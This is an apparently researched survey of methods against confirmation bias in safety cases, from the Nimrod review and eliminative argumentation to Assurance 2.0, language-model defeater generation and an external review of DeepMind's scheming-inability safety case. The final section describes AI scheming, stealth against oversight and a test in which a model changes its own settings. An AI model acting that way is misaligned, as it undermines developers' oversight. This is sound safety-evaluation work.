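In recommendation 22.2 of the Review, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". Each type of aircraft would still have only one document, a short risk case. The regulator would own it, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would help write it.

In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a short public statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The MOD rejected the other four, including his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the defence secretary thought that "name changes will add confusion" and that the MOD could achieve the same intent without one. For military aviation, the MOD accepted Haddon-Cave's definition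 of a risk case, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable), but used it to define a safety case. The panel later found that front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter.

Renaming the safety case a "risk case" would probably not have reduced bias much by itself. Under Haddon-Cave's definition, the author still has to confirm a claim, though a different one. The Nimrod project team classed the fire risk as "Tolerable" in a safety case, and it could have done the same in a risk case.

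In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three colleagues used the term "risk case" for something else. They suggested that whoever reviews an AI developer's safety case should also consider a risk case, a separate document that argues for the opposite of the safety case's main claim. A risk case in this sense is a kind of counter-case.

Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities such as the MOD had already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that Clymer and colleagues covered the idea only briefly and, correctly, that Haddon-Cave intended risk cases to replace safety cases, not to complement them. But the MOD rejected the name and kept most of the idea. Nobody had proposed an opposing document to the MOD, so its decision is no evidence about whether one would work. The defence secretary does seem to have been right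 about the confusion.

### Eliminative argumentation

A method called eliminative argumentation changes what authors do, whatever they call the document. Its principle is that a claim deserves belief only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it. In *Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein took this principle from the philosopher Francis Bacon and applied it to assurance cases. On this view, a passed test, such as the 8, 10, 12 that Wason's students tried, supports a claim only if somebody can say which doubt it removes.

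Goodenough and colleagues divide defeaters into three types by which part of an argument they attack. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim is false. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim may not follow even if the evidence is true. Tweety belongs to a species of bird that flies, but is still too young.

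The author looks for counterexamples to each claim in the argument, faults in each piece of evidence and exceptions to each step of reasoning. They break general doubts into more specific ones until they decide that no further doubt is credible. Goodenough and colleagues found it helpful to list the doubts before thinking about how to eliminate them. Doing so also makes it harder to leave out a doubt just because it has no good answer.

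They express the result as a pair of numbers. If an author has listed six doubts and eliminated five, confidence in the claim is 5|6, read as "five out of six". This is not a fraction, and it does not mean the claim is 83 percent likely to be true.

Suppose the makers of the imaginary infusion pump apply the method to their claim that the alarm sounds at least 30 minutes before the battery runs out. Their evidence is discharge tests on 20 batteries.

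| Doubt | Type | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse can mute the alarm. | Rebutting | They confirmed that the software prevents this. |
| A cold battery runs out too soon after the alarm. | Rebutting | They tested batteries at the lowest permitted temperature, and the alarm still came in time. |
| The timer used in the tests ran fast. | Undermining | They checked it against an accurate clock. |
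| The tests used software version 1.0, and the pump on sale runs version 1.1. | Undermining | They repeated the tests with version 1.1. |
| All 20 batteries came from one batch. | Undercutting | They tested batteries from five other batches. |
| All 20 batteries were new. | Undercutting | Nothing yet. |

The score is 5|6. The remaining doubt is the one that matters, because with a two-year-old battery this pump gives only eight minutes' warning. The score would be the same if the engineers had tested old batteries and fixed the alarm but forgotten to check the timer.

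Suppose nobody had thought about the age of the batteries. The list would contain five doubts, all eliminated, and the score would be 5|5, which denotes total confidence. The score would be better even though the pump would be no safer and the engineers would know less about it. An author could also raise the score from 5|6 to 9|10 by adding four trivial doubts and eliminating them.

Goodenough and colleagues partly deal with this. They say that the total number of doubts is not very interesting, and that readers should decide whether the remaining doubts matter. A reader who sees "all 20 batteries were new" can judge how serious that is, but this doesn't help with a doubt that is not on the list.

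They use "residual doubt" for every doubt that remains. It is safer to keep that term for a doubt whose risk someone has assessed and knowingly accepted. The doubt about old batteries is not residual in this sense, because the engineers have not finished their work.

The method does allow for the worry that something is missing. In an example about a medical device's keypad, Goodenough and colleagues include an undercutting defeater that the designers may not have identified every relevant design error. Such a defeater is easy to write but hard to eliminate, since that would take evidence about how thoroughly people had searched. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, says that an eliminative argument identifies all sources of doubt. No author could know that they had done this. The 2013 paper is more realistic, because it accepts that people can always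 find more doubts.

Another limit is that authors look for doubts about the claims they have already made. Even a complete list of reasons to doubt the 30-minute alarm would not include a false battery reading like the one in Fresenius Kabi's pumps, because the claim about the alarm would still be true. To find this fault, the author would have to question the higher step in the argument from "the dose is right and the alarm is on time" to "the pump is safe".

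### What BlackBerry QNX found

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system that other companies use in products where a software failure could hurt someone. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes what happened when the company tried eliminative argumentation on that system. Hobbs works for QNX, so this is a company's account of its own practice.

QNX had prepared six earlier assurance cases for the same product between 2010 and 2016, and each had satisfied the auditors. It wrote each argument once in GSN, because outside auditors expected it, and again as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. A Bayesian network attaches probabilities to the parts of an argument. Hobbs thought that GSN encouraged confirmation bias.

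For the 2018 certification, QNX kept GSN but added defeaters, and asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe. The engineers raised many possible problems and ruled out most of them. More than twenty were real and had been missed by the earlier cases, some in the company's procedures and some technical. QNX fixed the trivial ones immediately. For others that would take time to fix, it sent 13 "concession requests" to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In each one, QNX admitted that it was not fully following a paragraph of the relevant standard and set out a plan to fix this.

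Hobbs describes three of the problems. One involved code review at QNX, which requires programmers to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when someone had not followed it. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the author did not always publish new results with the next version. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

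The second problem was with a document for customers about bugs that could affect safety. The engineers deliberately doubted that it was complete, accurate and on time. They could not eliminate the doubt about timing, and an investigation found that the document was sometimes late. Managers now check its timing every quarter. The third problem was with tests that inject artificial faults into the core of the operating system to see how it responds. The engineers could not show that these faults were realistic, so the company started to improve the tests.

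These results are encouraging, partly because the six earlier cases provide a comparison that most reports of this kind lack. The comparison is imperfect because some of the problems may have arisen after 2016, and engineers trying a new method may have worked harder. Hobbs also accepts that ordinary audits could have found all three problems described, although they had not.

Most of what Hobbs describes went beyond wording. The company changed its tests and procedures, and told its certifier about faults that the certifier might never have found. It is less clear that the method made the operating system itself safer. Hobbs says it did, and that inverted questions also exposed faults in design and implementation, but gives no example of such a fault.

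The programmers' story suggests that they spoke up largely because of how the question was worded. They already knew about the missing results, but nobody had asked them in a way that made it natural to say so. Explicit requests for opposing reasons also worked in the studies that Nickerson cites. If the question is what matters, a company could get some of the benefit without drawing any defeaters. However, the engineers would still have to test or analyse the system to find faults that nobody has noticed.

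### A test on the Large Hadron Collider

QNX's engineers were looking for doubts about their own product, whereas *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes outsiders trying the method on a system at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Three of the four people who built the argument worked for Critical Systems Labs, a small Canadian company that specialises in assurance cases. Two of the company's staff, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, had published an account of their practical experience with eliminative argumentation in 2020, and both also co-wrote the CERN study.

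The Large Hadron Collider sends beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring. A single beam carries about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam could badly damage the machine. About 4,000 monitors detect particles leaving the beams. If they register too many, a protection system has 400 microseconds to divert the beams out of the ring into a large block of graphite.

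One claim in the argument is that the block will safely absorb a beam. A defeater for this claim is that a very concentrated beam could heat the block beyond its safe temperature. To eliminate the defeater, the team argued that the block can take the heat of one beam and has time to cool before the next. As evidence for the cooling, they cited a procedure that prevents an experiment from starting while the block may still be too hot.

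The finished argument had 506 parts and took 91.9 days, a small effort for a protection system that cost roughly $200 million. The team worked from public documents and identified doubts those documents did not state explicitly. CERN's experts confirmed all the defeaters in the argument and added only a handful of their own. Viger and colleagues conclude that the method finds valid doubts and misses few.

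The first half of this conclusion seems well supported. The second half depends on how many missing doubts the experts could notice. They commented on an argument someone else had already drawn, so they may have overlooked gaps, as the car mechanics did in the fault-tree experiment. Asking an expert to list doubts before seeing the argument would have been a better check.

The people who built the argument also had some prior knowledge of the machine, because their company had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012. CERN staff were among their co-authors on the study. CERN's engineers may have known about a doubt for years without mentioning it in a public document, so the study is better evidence about finding doubts than about improving a machine.

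### Hawkins's method

Richard Hawkins of the University of York proposes that authors challenge their argument while they are still building it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* describes his six-stage method, which needs no new notation. The author writes one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, chooses a response to each and carries out the responses before starting the next level. Independent reviewers examine the case at suitable points during this process, and someone keeps checking it once the system is in use.

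At each level the author treats the argument as a proposal that may turn out to be wrong. The experiments by Tetlock and his colleagues support questioning the argument at this stage, since the author has not yet committed to a conclusion. The method also partly answers Leveson's complaint about timing, because a challenge can still change an unfinished design.

Hawkins allows five responses to a challenge. The author can rebut it, or change the system or the argument. If the challenge is about uncertainty, the author can add a separate argument for confidence in the doubtful part. If it concerns how people will use the system, the author can specify what the operators must do, or arrange to monitor for signs of trouble.

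The worked example is an insulin pump whose hazard log has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. One challenge is that the log may be incomplete. The author argues that experienced people followed a rigorous process and that others reviewed the log thoroughly, and offers a scheme for users to report new hazards. Another challenge is that some patients are allergic to the materials, as experience with earlier pumps shows. The author responds by adding allergic reactions to the log and a new claim to the safety case.

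The challenge about allergies was clearly more useful by the test of corrective and defensive effects, since it changed the hazard list. The general worry about completeness mostly led to an argument about process, which could be true even if the log had no entry for allergies. Only the reporting scheme might reveal a missing hazard, and probably only after a patient had been harmed. In an earlier account of the CERN argument, Millet, Diemert and colleagues observe that published examples often rely on generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified". Generic doubts are not much better, because authors can answer them with claims of the same kind.

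Hawkins also tells authors to be "reasonable and proportionate" and to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the safety case, since without some limit the work would never end. But the author decides what counts as serious, and an engineer who is sure that batteries age slowly will not think battery ageing worth writing down as a challenge. Hawkins accepts that an author may find no significant challenge at some levels, and thinks the search itself then builds confidence. That is reasonable after a good search, but a bad search will also make the author more confident.

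The method has not yet had a serious trial. The insulin pump is a simplified example, and Hawkins leaves for future work both applying the method to more complex systems and evaluating how well independent developers can use it.

### Whether authors list only the doubts they can answer

All these methods rely on authors to raise doubts that could embarrass them. Hobbs expects that once engineers have argued that a system is unsafe, it "should then be possible to eliminate all of those arguments". The engineers therefore know that somebody will have to resolve each doubt they raise, and that a difficult one could delay the product. An engineer who suspects that old batteries are a problem, but whose manager wants to launch in March, may write about the timer instead.

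QNX's experience shows that authors do not always behave like this. Its engineers listed doubts they could not eliminate, and some of these led to months of further work or to an admission to the certifier. The concession requests probably made this easier, because QNX could admit a problem, promise to fix it and carry on. Being honest would have been much harder if every open doubt had meant losing the certificate. Hobbs acknowledges that the method may not suit a company trying to "push an inadequate product through certification", although such companies need it most.

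An honest author can also leave out the hardest doubts because they never come to mind. A reader can't tell from the list that these doubts are missing, and a longer list makes the author seem more thorough. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that reassure people without good reason. A list of answered doubts could easily have that effect.

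Someone who has not seen the author's list could check it with fairly little work by studying the system and writing their own. Suppose the author of a safety case lists 20 doubts and an outsider lists 10, six of which are also on the author's list. By the same reasoning as for the two reviewers of the whole-airspace safety case, there are about 33 doubts in all, and probably more, with at least nine on neither list.

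The comparison would also help to show whether the author had left out doubts that were hard to answer. If the author had eliminated 18 of the 20 doubts on the first list, but the engineers could eliminate just one of the four that only the outsider had found, the author's list would look selective. Four doubts are too few to prove that it was, and the outsider may know about different things. But a company could learn over several projects whether its authors tend to leave out the hardest doubts.

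Even if the list is complete and honest, people may not act on it. BAE's work on the Nimrod listed the fire risk as an open hazard, but the project team then called it tolerable. Whoever decides to leave a doubt open should therefore be someone who did not write the safety case and does not need it finished by a particular date.

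## Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters by people and language models

Competent outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but they usually look at a safety case only occasionally, and mostly when it is nearly finished. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) therefore propose that safety case authors challenge their own argument at every step of writing it. Researchers have since used this method on a safety case from Google DeepMind.

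Unlike eliminative argumentation, Assurance 2.0 keeps the usual positive argument. It holds the argument's reasoning and evidence to stricter standards and records the doubts people raise about it.

### Stricter reasoning

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to make each step of the argument deductive instead of inductive if they can. In a deductive step, the claim above must be true if everything below it is true. Making a step deductive often requires adding a "side-claim" that states the conditions under which the step works.

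The argument for the imaginary infusion pump goes from a correct dose and a timely battery alarm to the claim that the pump is acceptably safe. To make that step deductive, the author would have to add that a wrong dose and a loss of power without warning are the only ways the pump could seriously harm a patient. Once written down, this premise is obviously false, because the pump's own hazard analysis also lists air in the infusion line. The gap was much easier to miss in the original wording, which said that the sub-claims deal with "the most serious" hazards.

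The author would still need evidence that the hazard analysis itself is complete, and that has to come from studying the pump.

The finished case has to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and are sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always remain, and the standard allows them if people have identified, examined and consciously accepted them.

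Indefeasibility is a useful rule for when to stop working, but nobody can check it completely, because an author who has overlooked a doubt feels just as sure as one who has not. How far to trust the author's judgement depends on the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contrasts an AI coding agent that might scheme against its developer with a superintelligence that does not yet exist. People can list the coding agent's routes to harm fairly easily, but a claim to have considered every credible doubt about the superintelligence would be hard to believe.

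### How authors settle a doubt

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which anyone working on a safety case can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The supporting software then treats that part and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, so nobody can close the case until someone has investigated the doubt.

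Suppose someone attaches a doubt to the pump's battery tests. An engineer looks into it and sharpens it into a specific defeater, that all 20 batteries were new. The engineer then builds a small argument underneath the defeater to establish whether it is a real problem. There are three possible results:

- The defeater is sustained. A two-year-old battery gives only eight minutes' warning, so the manufacturer has to change the pump or narrow the claim.
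- The defeater is refuted. Old batteries turn out to give enough warning, and the engineers can keep the exchange as a comment for later readers who have the same worry.
- The defeater becomes a residual doubt. It is valid, but someone has assessed the risk, judged it small enough and recorded the decision to accept it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, although more than two might occur on the same mission. The people writing the safety case can estimate how likely this is and how bad the consequences would be, then decide whether to accept the risk. A sound decision depends on a sound estimate. The Nimrod project team also recorded a decision about the aircraft's fire risk, but based it on false statements about the aircraft.

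The method has two gaps that matter for confirmation bias. The 2024 report explains how to record and resolve defeaters but leaves how to search for them to a separate document. Bloomfield and colleagues compare this search to hazard analysis, so it is the harder and more important part of the work. The software also assumes that each step of the argument is sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this default to a tick box because a defeater records the reason for an objection, but it makes an unexamined step look the same as one that passed careful examination.

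### Building a counter-case

A counter-case argues for the opposite of the safety case's main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, since that team may think of doubts the first team would not. They also suggest starting by reversing the original argument, which means attacking each of its claims and defending each defeater that the first team says it has dealt with.

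The second team has an advantage because it needs only one strong defeater, while the safety case has to withstand all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the advantage attackers have over defenders in computer security. For the same reason, a failed counter-case proves little unless the team searched hard and had access to the system.

They worry that a completely independent counter-case could have such a different structure that its objections would be irrelevant to the original. That is a drawback, but the different structure may also be the best reason to build one. For example, a false battery reading made Fresenius Kabi's pumps sound an alarm and shut down. If the imaginary pump had this fault, a team that reversed its safety argument would attack the claim about 30 minutes' warning and find it true. A team that started from "the infusion stops while the patient still needs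 it" would ask what can stop the motor, and one answer is the alarm system.

In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the usefulness of counter-cases still had to be evaluated. They also suggested a milder alternative, in which authors argue for several related claims, for example that the system is safe in a different environment. An author who tried to argue that the pump is safe in an ambulance would probably learn something about its safety on a ward.

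### Evidence that would have appeared anyway

Authors naturally ask whether their evidence fits their claim. Assurance 2.0 adds the question of how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Philosophers have proposed several formulas, called confirmation measures, for comparing the two. A popular one, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim in 1952, is:

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

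P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that makes no difference, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the manufacturer claims that the pump gives at least 30 minutes' warning throughout its working life. If this is true, 20 new batteries will pass their tests with a probability of, say, 0.95. If it is false, the most likely reason is that batteries weaken with age, and new ones could still pass, say with probability 0.60. The measure is (0.95 − 0.60) / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.23. Two-year-old batteries would have, say, only a 0.05 chance of passing if the claim were false, so testing them instead would raise the measure to (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.90.

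| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New batteries pass | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Two-year-old batteries pass | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A pump comes with a convincing safety case | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

An engineer who asked only the first question would answer 0.95 for both tests and think them equally good. Asking the second question shows that much of the evidence from new batteries would have appeared anyway. The last row gives the measure for the earlier example of safe and unsafe pumps, which expresses Leveson's objection as a single number.

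The measure rates the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that never misses a disease but wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people. A positive result scores 0.82, yet if only 1 percent of people have the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 9 percent chance of having it. A claim can also be probable when the new evidence for it is weak. An engineer who is already 90 percent sure of the pump's alarm would be 93 percent sure after the tests on new batteries.

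The second question also exposes badly worded claims. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an analyst reports that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count, so the analyst has to say that it passed N tests in a row and never failed.

A story from the Second World War shows a similar gap between what people measured and what they concluded. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, although the count seemed to favour the fuselage. The count included only aircraft that had survived, and most of those hit in the engines had not come back.

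Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers into the formula, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. That seems right, because the exact figures for the pump are guesses and the benefit comes from asking the question. But the answer depends on what the author can imagine. An engineer who has never thought about ageing will assume any test would reveal a bad alarm, and will put the second probability at 0.05 for new batteries as well. The formula then gives 0.90 for the weaker evidence, which is worse than having no formula. Someone other than the author should therefore estimate the second probability, or at least list the ways the claim could be false.

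### Confidence in the whole argument

Many researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway published an examination of 12 such methods. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reproduces one of these examples, an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated each hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, confidence that the system is safe falls only from about 90.0 to 86.4 percent. A manager who saw only the final figure could not tell that the hazard analysis was almost certainly incomplete.

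Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier calculations had the opposite problem. One multiplied the confidence levels of the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both to part of an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95 percent confidence in its conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could reach such levels when the evidence involved predictions, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still.

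In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these two calculations for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly reflect the argument's content. Their new method takes account of how the supporting claims relate to each other. It averages confidence in the claims if each covers a separate part of the problem, but confidence can rise if they cover the same part in different ways, as testing a program and analysing its code might. The method then multiplies the result by confidence in any side-claim.

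In the hazard list example, the new method gives much more sensible figures: 89.9 percent if the list is 99.9 percent certain to be complete, 76.5 percent if it is 85 percent certain, and 0.009 percent if it is 0.01 percent certain. In practice the last one would never be calculated, because Assurance 2.0 requires a check that the argument is sound before any calculation, and a side-claim that is almost certainly false would fail that check.

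Bloomfield and Rushby give the same reply to other counterexamples, such as an argument in which 19 strong claims hide one very weak one. They admit that their new method is not very sensitive to a single weak claim, but say that people would already have rejected such an argument. Another objection is that splitting a claim can raise the average confidence. Two claims with 95 and 50 percent confidence average 72.5 percent. If the author splits the first into ten claims, each still at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller claim should be lower.

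These replies work if the people making the judgements are careful and impartial. An engineer who wrongly believes that the hazard list is complete will approve the side-claim, enter 99.9 percent and get a reassuring answer. The December 2025 method corrects the arithmetic, but arithmetic cannot detect bias in the figures people enter. Bloomfield and Rushby make the calculation secondary to logical checks and debate about defeaters. They recall that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, while engineers had serious worries about its seals.

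### Language models as challengers

Thinking of defeaters takes time and experience, and authors may overlook the ones they would rather not find. A language model is not under schedule pressure and can produce a long list in minutes. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) reported the first experiment on how well this works. They gave GPT-3.5, already an old model, one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find. The claims came from the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider and a smaller one about a drone's battery. People had already written a total of 123 defeaters for the two arguments.

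The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, often ones that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim was that a system would respond to the loss of a 10-megahertz signal, and the model missed the human analysts' question of whether this was the right signal to monitor. The model also suggested five plausible new doubts about the drone, including that birds might attack it, which does happen.

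*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a more practical test, in which a model generated about 170 defeaters. Reviewers found that about 52 percent gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and that about 5 percent were hopelessly irrelevant or incoherent. Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing safety cases and added about 32 percent of its suggestions. About 30 percent of the defeaters in this study came only from the model, and about 23 percent came only from people.

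Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four models to apply Kelly's review steps to four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump. The models wrote 960 reviews, and one of the researchers rated them from 1 (best) to 5. For criticism and defeat, the hardest step, prompts that guided the models through the task produced very informative reviews, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.7, but usefulness ratings were only between 2.7 and 3.55. The best model did much better at checking the form of the diagram, with a usefulness rating of 1.55.

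The infusion pump's safety case contained a claim, labelled G3, that the makers had dealt with the risk of overdose, but nothing supported it. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both flagged the missing support, but Gemini also flagged a second claim labelled G3 that did have support. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to check the models' reviews. The four models' ratings of the safety cases also differed, often by more than chance would predict.

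Barrett and colleagues propose a different job for language models: estimating how likely each part of an argument is to be true. They base this on the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing the others' reasoning. In their version, every expert is a language model. They argue that outsiders could repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is rarely possible with a company's own experts. This is an advantage, but a panel of models trained on similar material could make the same mistake every time. Barrett and colleagues still want people from outside the company to look for defeaters. They call these people "safety-case red-teamers" and give them the explicit goal of finding flaws.

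### What the tests counted

These experiments used models well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The way researchers measured success is a more lasting problem.

*CoDefeater* mainly measured how closely a model's doubts matched a list that people had already written. This shows that a model can save safety-case authors some work, but the main test would give no credit for the most valuable kind of doubt, one missing from the list. The researchers also looked for new doubts about the drone and judged them by whether they seemed reasonable. They mention some far-fetched suggestions about budgets but do not report how many useless suggestions the model made.

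People do not agree about what makes a defeater good, either. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed the ratings from the project that Viger presented, in which two reviewers had scored each defeater on what was wrong, where and why. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For a car's cruise control system, they gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

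Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating and report an average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.84. This is less impressive than it looks because the score seems to count an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer. Where one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, both answers would count. Against individual reviewers, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top score for "what" to 47 of 50 defeaters from the collider, so it would be almost useless for filtering out bad ones.

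The practitioners in Viger's study provide better evidence because they had to decide whether each doubt belonged in their safety case. But engineers can add a doubt to a safety case without changing the system. None of these studies counted how many suggestions led engineers to find a fault or change a design, which they would need to do to show a corrective effect. Researchers could measure this on a system with known faults by asking engineers to investigate the model's suggestions, then counting the faults found and the hours spent on false alarms.

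Even a model that did well would work mostly from the document. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's warning that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

### Defeaters that inflate confidence

Viger argues that a language model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because a false defeater creates false doubt and makes engineers too cautious. This is true of one false defeater, but suppose a model suggests 300 doubts about the pump, and the engineers accept 100 and dismiss the rest. They can then write in the safety case that they considered 300 objections and resolved them all. If the doubt about old batteries was among the 200 they dismissed, that statement makes an unsafe pump look thoroughly examined.

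Assurance 2.0 is somewhat exposed to this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that confidence should be related to the number and severity of the defeaters that authors have considered and dealt with. Severity is a sensible measure, but an author can increase the number with almost no effort, especially with a language model.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn about superficial and "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and about "defeater hacking", in which authors omit, misclassify or select defeaters to make a safety case look robust. They cite earlier work for these warnings and do not measure how common either problem is. They also found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which nobody can usefully investigate.

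Their remedy, based on a review of 46 papers, is a standard record for each defeater. The record covers which claim is in doubt and why it matters, who raised the doubt and with what expertise, when and where the problem arises, what the safety case's authors did about it, and which risks remain. Most importantly, the authors have to explain why they dismissed a defeater, so that a reviewer can check their reasoning.

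If the defeater about the pump is marked only "dismissed", a reviewer cannot tell why. Adding the reason, as in "dismissed because the supplier's data show no loss of capacity in the first two years", lets the reviewer ask for the data and check whether the explanation is wrong.

One of the published example cards concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The defeater is that the sensors may disagree, for instance because of a blocked view or radar clutter, and the drone may then ignore an obstacle. The main remedy on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too near the sun, which might help with glare but would do nothing about radar clutter. The card would pass a check for completeness because every section is filled in, but an attentive reader can see that the remedy covers only part of the problem. The card lists the defeater as open and records a remaining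 risk of missing other aircraft.

Cards are also a kind of checklist. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), from the same group, provides another by sorting defeaters into types to help developers and reviewers cover more of them. Both could prompt people to think of doubts they would have missed. But the fault-tree experiments suggest that people tend to overlook what a list leaves out, and the cards cover only doubts that someone has already raised. Gohar and colleagues have tried their cards on example systems and leave studies with real users to future work.

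They accept that defeater hacking could continue even with the cards, and suggest third-party assessment and software that extracts doubts from logs and records of past failures. Such software would take away some of the author's choice over which doubts to include. For example, a program that compared the Nimrod safety case with the RAF's maintenance records would have raised a doubt about fuel leaks even if no one at BAE had wanted to raise it.

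## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable language model. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, they argued that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The paper also describes the tests they relied on. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt by a team from outside the company to show that the argument failed, and what that team found.

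### DeepMind's argument

The main claim is that an AI model in a particular deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". A misaligned model has aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind therefore does not have to show that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder than showing that it lacks an ability.

The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
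- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth, or it lacks the situational awareness.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument for a later model. It defines stealth as a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as its ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. Google expects any severe harm to come from sabotage of code, research or people's decisions.

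DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with its staff. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. DeepMind cited expert consensus for the situational awareness requirement. The second branch depends on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one awareness test, the model gets a task that needs a longer answer than its settings allow, and can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

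If the first branch is right, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities. Suppose it were 90 percent sure that the model lacked stealth and, independently, 90 percent sure that it lacked situational awareness. The chance that the model had both would be 1 percent. But if either ability were enough to cause severe harm, the relevant figure would be the chance that the model had at least one, which is 19 percent. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the first branch, which DeepMind supported with reasoning and citations, not experiments.

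### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield helped design the review and write it up.

The team had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended meaning of the main claim before the project started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. (METR, an independent evaluator, had already reviewed risk reports from the AI company Anthropic, with more involvement from the developer.)

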